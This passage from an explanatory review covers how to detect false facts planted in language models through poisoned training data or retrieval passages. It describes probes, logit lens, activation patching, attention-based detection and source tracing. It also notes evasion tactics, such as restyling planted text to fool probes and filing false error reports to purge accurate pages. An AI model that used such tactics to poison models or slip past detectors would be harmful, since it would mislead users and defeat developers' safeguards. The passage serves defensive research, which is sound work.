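The team then designed a stricter probe. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not planted. They trained the probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. They included planted true facts to keep the probe from merely learning which facts came from synthetic documents.

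This probe identified most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones: all the claims about events after the model's training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. No linear probe of this kind could separate them from genuine knowledge, though a more complex classifier might have. Leaving the planted true facts out of the probe's training helped it catch more of the claims about earlier events, but not all of them, and it still missed every claim about later events.

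A probe may flag a false claim even if the model doesn't doubt it. The team found that one of the stricter probes relied partly on features linked to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may have picked up their style. An attacker could remove that clue by presenting the methane claim as old, unremarkable knowledge.

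The stricter probe also had an advantage a developer would lack, because it was trained on other false claims planted in the same model by the same method. A developer could plant false claims in a copy of the model and train a probe on those, but an attacker's documents might leave different traces in the model.

### Where the false answer appears

Churina and colleagues looked for the layer at which their poisoned models switched to the false answer. They used a *logit lens*, which treats each layer's activations as if they were the final ones and calculates the most likely next token. At each layer, they subtracted the raw score of the false answer's first token from that of the true answer's first token.

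When at least half of the training passages were false, the false answers in a 36-layer model became more probable than the true ones mainly after layer 25. For the question about the fastest animal, the poisoned model still gave "cheetah" a higher probability than "tiger" at layer 24. The two were tied around layer 28, and the final score was −11.5, which means "tiger" was about 100,000 times as probable as "cheetah". An early checkpoint of the same model ended at about +4.5, in favour of "cheetah".

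The pattern was different for other questions. For example, a model trained to call a zebra an okapi favoured the wrong animal as early as layer 9. With 10% false passages, the model gave the false answer to about 8% of the questions, but a developer who looked only at the average final score would miss these errors because it stayed between +3 and +4 over all 52 facts.

Churina and colleagues suggest that a poisoned model still retrieves the right answer but fails to maintain it through the last layers. However, the average scores in the middle layers were close to zero even early in training. The lens may be unable to show most answers, true or false, until the later layers.

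As a causal test, the team used *activation patching*. While the poisoned model processed a question, they replaced its activations at one layer with those from a clean checkpoint given the same question. This restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases. Patching worked best in the last eight of the model's 36 layers, and replacing three neighbouring layers together did not consistently improve the results. The more strongly a model favoured the false answer, the less patching helped.

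Patching late layers works partly because copying the last layer's activations nearly amounts to copying the clean model's next word, so its success is little evidence of where the false fact is stored. Patching is also an odd repair, because anyone who has the clean checkpoint could use it instead.

Asking a model to explain its answers is easier, but it may not expose the falsehood. Early in training, the poisoned models wrote coherent justifications for their false answers. One wrote that helium's atomic number was 4 because its nucleus had four protons, but helium has two. Comparing answers in two languages gave a weak clue. Correct answers became rarer in both English and Russian, but the English answers moved towards the planted falsehood, while more of the Russian answers were unclear.

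### Comparing a new model with the old one

A developer who updates a model normally keeps the previous version and can ask both versions the same questions. Churina and colleagues recommend tracking how the model's preference between competing answers changes from one version to the next. Suppose a developer tests a million facts and the preferred answer changes for 1% of them. Most of these 10,000 changes may be legitimate, such as those reflecting Indonesia's new membership of BRICS. Checking each changed answer against a source would cost about $120 at the 1.2 cents per citation mentioned earlier.

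Comparing a model's answers with those of its previous version takes far less work than checking a whole corpus, but the list of questions has to cover the planted claim. A list of a million questions could easily include none about the gas that heals Roman concrete. The comparison also fails if the previous version had already learned the falsehood, and it is of little use on new subjects for which the previous version had no settled answer.

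Looking only for changed answers would also miss some facts. In the capital city experiments, the true answer sometimes stayed ahead but lost nearly all of its large lead. A developer should therefore also investigate large changes in the score, even when the preferred answer stays the same.

### Right answers and wrong decisions

A model can answer a direct question correctly and still make a wrong decision that depends on the same fact. Tian and Rizoiu measured this with their guessing game. Each board has eight city cards, including the true capital of a country and the planted false one. Without seeing the board, the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers. Any two cards differ on four of the seven questions, so the rule can correct one wrong answer.

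For every model trained on false capitals, the team trained a control on the same text with the true capitals. The dose was 1,000 per country for all false statements in the table.

| Model | False capital preferred in direct tests | False capital picked in game: control, poisoned | Correct picks in game: control, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9%, 21.3% | 56.5%, 34.4% |
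| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6%, 5.6% | 88.7%, 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8%, 4.9% | 91.4%, 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4%, 6.8% | 84.7%, 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1%, 2.8% | 95.8%, 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1%, 13.4% | 88.1%, 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3%, 2.7% | 99.4%, 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6%, 6.4% | 84.2%, 78.9% |

The poisoned models nearly always preferred the false capital in direct tests, but in the game they picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the controls did. The game's design explains part of the gap. To beat the true capital, the false one usually has to win three of the four questions that separate them. But even on just one of these questions, the smallest poisoned model favoured the false capital only 42.4% of the time, compared with about 27% to 29% for models trained on true capitals.

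The direct tests overestimate how often the models act on the false fact, but counting only how often they choose the false capital underestimates the damage. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, while it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often. If some of a model's answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the rule may select a third city. Someone investigating that mistake might not connect it to the planted claim.

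A model could pass the direct test on a fact and still choose the falsehood elsewhere. At the lower dose of 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital for nearly half the facts. Those facts made up 26 of the 63 boards on which the smaller model's pick changed from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of the 18 for the larger model. Two controls trained with different random seeds differed in this way on only about 3 and 1.5 boards. In three model families, some written answers also named the false capital even though the true one had scored higher in the direct test.

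Correcting the facts did not always repair the decisions. In the experiment where corrected models scored below chance, there were 696 boards out of 825 on which they preferred the true capital in all five direct tests, yet the game still ended on a wrong card. The false capital was picked on only 25 boards. The models had largely lost the ability to answer the game's questions, and answered "true" about as often when that was wrong as when it was right. This result comes from three runs of one kind of model. With Llama and Gemma, the same correction also damaged models that had never trained on false capitals.

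### A story that outlasts its number

Tian and Rizoiu's second case used real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires. They trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 misleading passages, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens. For comparison, they trained one set of control models on corrected versions of the posts and another on neutral text. They trained each version three times, then gave it 12 prompts asking for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

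Models trained on the misleading posts asserted in 15 of 36 answers that people had been arrested for arson. Models trained on neutral text did so in 1 of 36, and those trained on corrected posts in 3 of 36. The count varied widely across the three runs on misleading posts, at two, five and eight out of 12, but no control run had more than one. Thirteen of the 15 assertions were responses to prompts that did not mention arson.

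Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number of arrests stated in the posts, 183. Others gave 133, 13 or 18. A developer who searched the model's answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

To find out why, the team wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. When the passages used the phrase "arrests for arson", the models falsely claimed arrests in 58.3% of answers if the number given was the accurate one, 24, and in 66.7% if it was 183. When the passages correctly described people as charged over deliberately lit fires, the models never made the false claim, even with the number 183. The models had learned the false relationship separately from the false number. A test for the methane claim should therefore look for the false mechanism as well as the invented mineral.

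The team also asked the models how many people had been charged and used each reply in two decisions, with thresholds of 50 and 100. Later in training, the misled models answered 183 in only 3 of 48 replies, down from 22. Yet wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 of 96, because the models gave other numbers that were also too high.

Some of those errors had other causes. Models trained on neutral text made 68 wrong decisions and those trained on corrected posts made 48, and no model in any group gave the right number by the end. The accounts of arson arrests are stronger evidence of the posts' effect, because such accounts were rare in both control groups.

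### What a benchmark can miss

The controls also help in interpreting a fall in a general benchmark score, because only the part of the fall that exceeds the control's might come from the falsehood. On MMLU, a broad academic exam, a model trained on false capitals lost 0.31 percentage points more than one trained on true capitals, or about 44 of 14,042 questions. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from a loss of 0.855 points to a gain of 0.235. In a second pair of runs, on the spleen instead of capital cities, the poisoned model's score fell by 8.0 points, only 0.2 points more than its control's.

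A developer who compared the new model only with the original might blame false data for a loss that accurate text would also have caused. If the developer compared it with a matched control instead, they would see almost no difference and might wrongly conclude that the data was clean. Scores for single subjects are also hard to interpret. The anatomy score fell by 15.6 points after the spleen training, but it also fell by 10.4 points after training on capitals.

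Routine testing should include general benchmarks, questions about particular facts, and tasks that depend on those facts. A developer can check whether false content caused a change by comparing the model with a matched control, trained on the same text with the false statements replaced by true ones, but this requires knowing which statements to replace.

### Attention to a planted passage

When a false claim comes from a retrieved passage, a developer can watch how the model uses that passage while it answers. *When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that answers based on planted passages had higher average token probabilities than clean answers and varied less when the model answered the same question ten times. Low confidence may therefore be a poor warning sign.

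The proposed reason is that attackers write passages to make one answer as probable as possible. A page that plainly names methane leaves the model less to work out than several accurate pages that each give part of the explanation. A filter that rejected uncertain answers could therefore remove accurate ones and keep the false one.

Ren and colleagues instead examined *attention*, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes as the model produces the next one. They added up the attention each retrieved passage received during the answer, divided it by the passage's length and converted the results to shares, w. The spread of attention is the entropy of these shares:

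H = −(w₁ log w₁ + w₂ log w₂ + … + wₙ log wₙ)

If five passages each have a share of 0.2, the entropy is 1.61. If two planted passages have shares of 0.45 and 0.40 and the other three have 0.05 each, it falls to 1.18. The team's detector, D-SCAN, combines this measure with others based on attention to single tokens. It learns from labelled clean and poisoned cases, but it doesn't need the true answer to a new question.

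The test used Llama 3.1 8B and questions that require facts from several documents. In the poisoned cases, two of the five passages were planted. The table shows how often each method would rank a random poisoned case as more suspicious than a random clean one; guessing would give 50%.

| Question collection | D-SCAN, ten answers per question | D-SCAN, one answer | Qwen2.5-7B, asked to detect poisoning |
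|---|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki | 93% | 87% | 85% |
| HotpotQA | 83% | 80% | 79% |
| Musique | 91% | 88% | 85% |

D-SCAN also worked when the planted passages failed to change the answer, so it could warn an operator before an attack succeeds. But with one answer per question, it was only one to three points better than asking a small language model. That model's result was not typical, since larger Qwen models did considerably worse.

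The tests contained equal numbers of clean and poisoned cases, which makes the detector look more useful than it would be in practice. With one answer per question, its F1 score was about 0.80 on two of the collections. A recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% would produce that score. If only one question in a hundred involved planted passages, a detector with those rates would be right about roughly 4% of the questions it flagged.

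Attention might also concentrate when no passage has been planted. A question about a single fact may need only one good passage, whereas the test questions favored spreading attention across several. All the planted passages came from the PoisonedRAG method, which matches them closely to the question, so plainly written false pages might produce a weaker signal. An operator also needs access to the model's attention weights, which commercial services usually do not provide.

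### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

After someone reports a wrong answer, an operator can search for the passage that caused it. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGOrigin, which does this without access to the model's weights. It ranks the collection by similarity to the question and gives the model one small batch of passages at a time. It stops when half of the batches no longer produce the wrong answer, which usually leaves a few dozen candidates.

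RAGOrigin then scores each candidate on how similar it is to the question, how well it helps a language model predict the question, and how probable it makes the wrong answer. It puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them, then divides the candidates into two groups and labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

On two large question collections and nine kinds of attack, RAGOrigin classified 97% to 100% of the candidate passages correctly and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless ones. When the team removed the flagged passages, the attacks almost never succeeded. Tracing one answer took about two seconds and cost less than a tenth of a cent. These figures apply to the few dozen candidates for an answer already known to be wrong, so they don't show that the method could find planted claims by scanning a whole text collection.

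RAGOrigin always divides the candidate passages into two groups, so it can identify one group as the source of an error that came from the model itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask the model the same question without any passages, and attribute the error to the model if it gives the same wrong answer. This check correctly identified 97% of ordinary model errors in their tests. But a model that had learned the methane claim in training would also repeat it without passages, so an operator could mistake a planted claim for an ordinary error.

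Cui and Liu's method goes further and looks for the exact words responsible for the wrong answer. It hides one retrieved passage at a time and reruns the model to find which omission weakens that answer most. It then does the same with sentences and phrases inside that passage, narrowing the text each time. If a page is accurate apart from the gas, an operator could remove only the false words.

The method's F1 score measures how closely the characters it marked matched the planted text. Averaged over six models, the score ranged from 0.860 to 0.978 on Natural Questions and from 0.694 to 0.955 on MS MARCO, depending on the attack. On MS MARCO, up to 23% of the marked characters were not part of the planted text. The method could also work less well when several passages make the same claim, because hiding one may leave the answer unchanged. It allows up to three rounds of hiding text, which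 may be too few for a large campaign.

Both methods assume that whoever reports an error is honest. Someone could report "carbon dioxide" as a wrong answer, and the system would trace it to the accurate pages about Roman concrete and mark them for removal. Zhang and colleagues recommend human review to prevent this. The reviewer would still need a reliable source to check which gas is correct.
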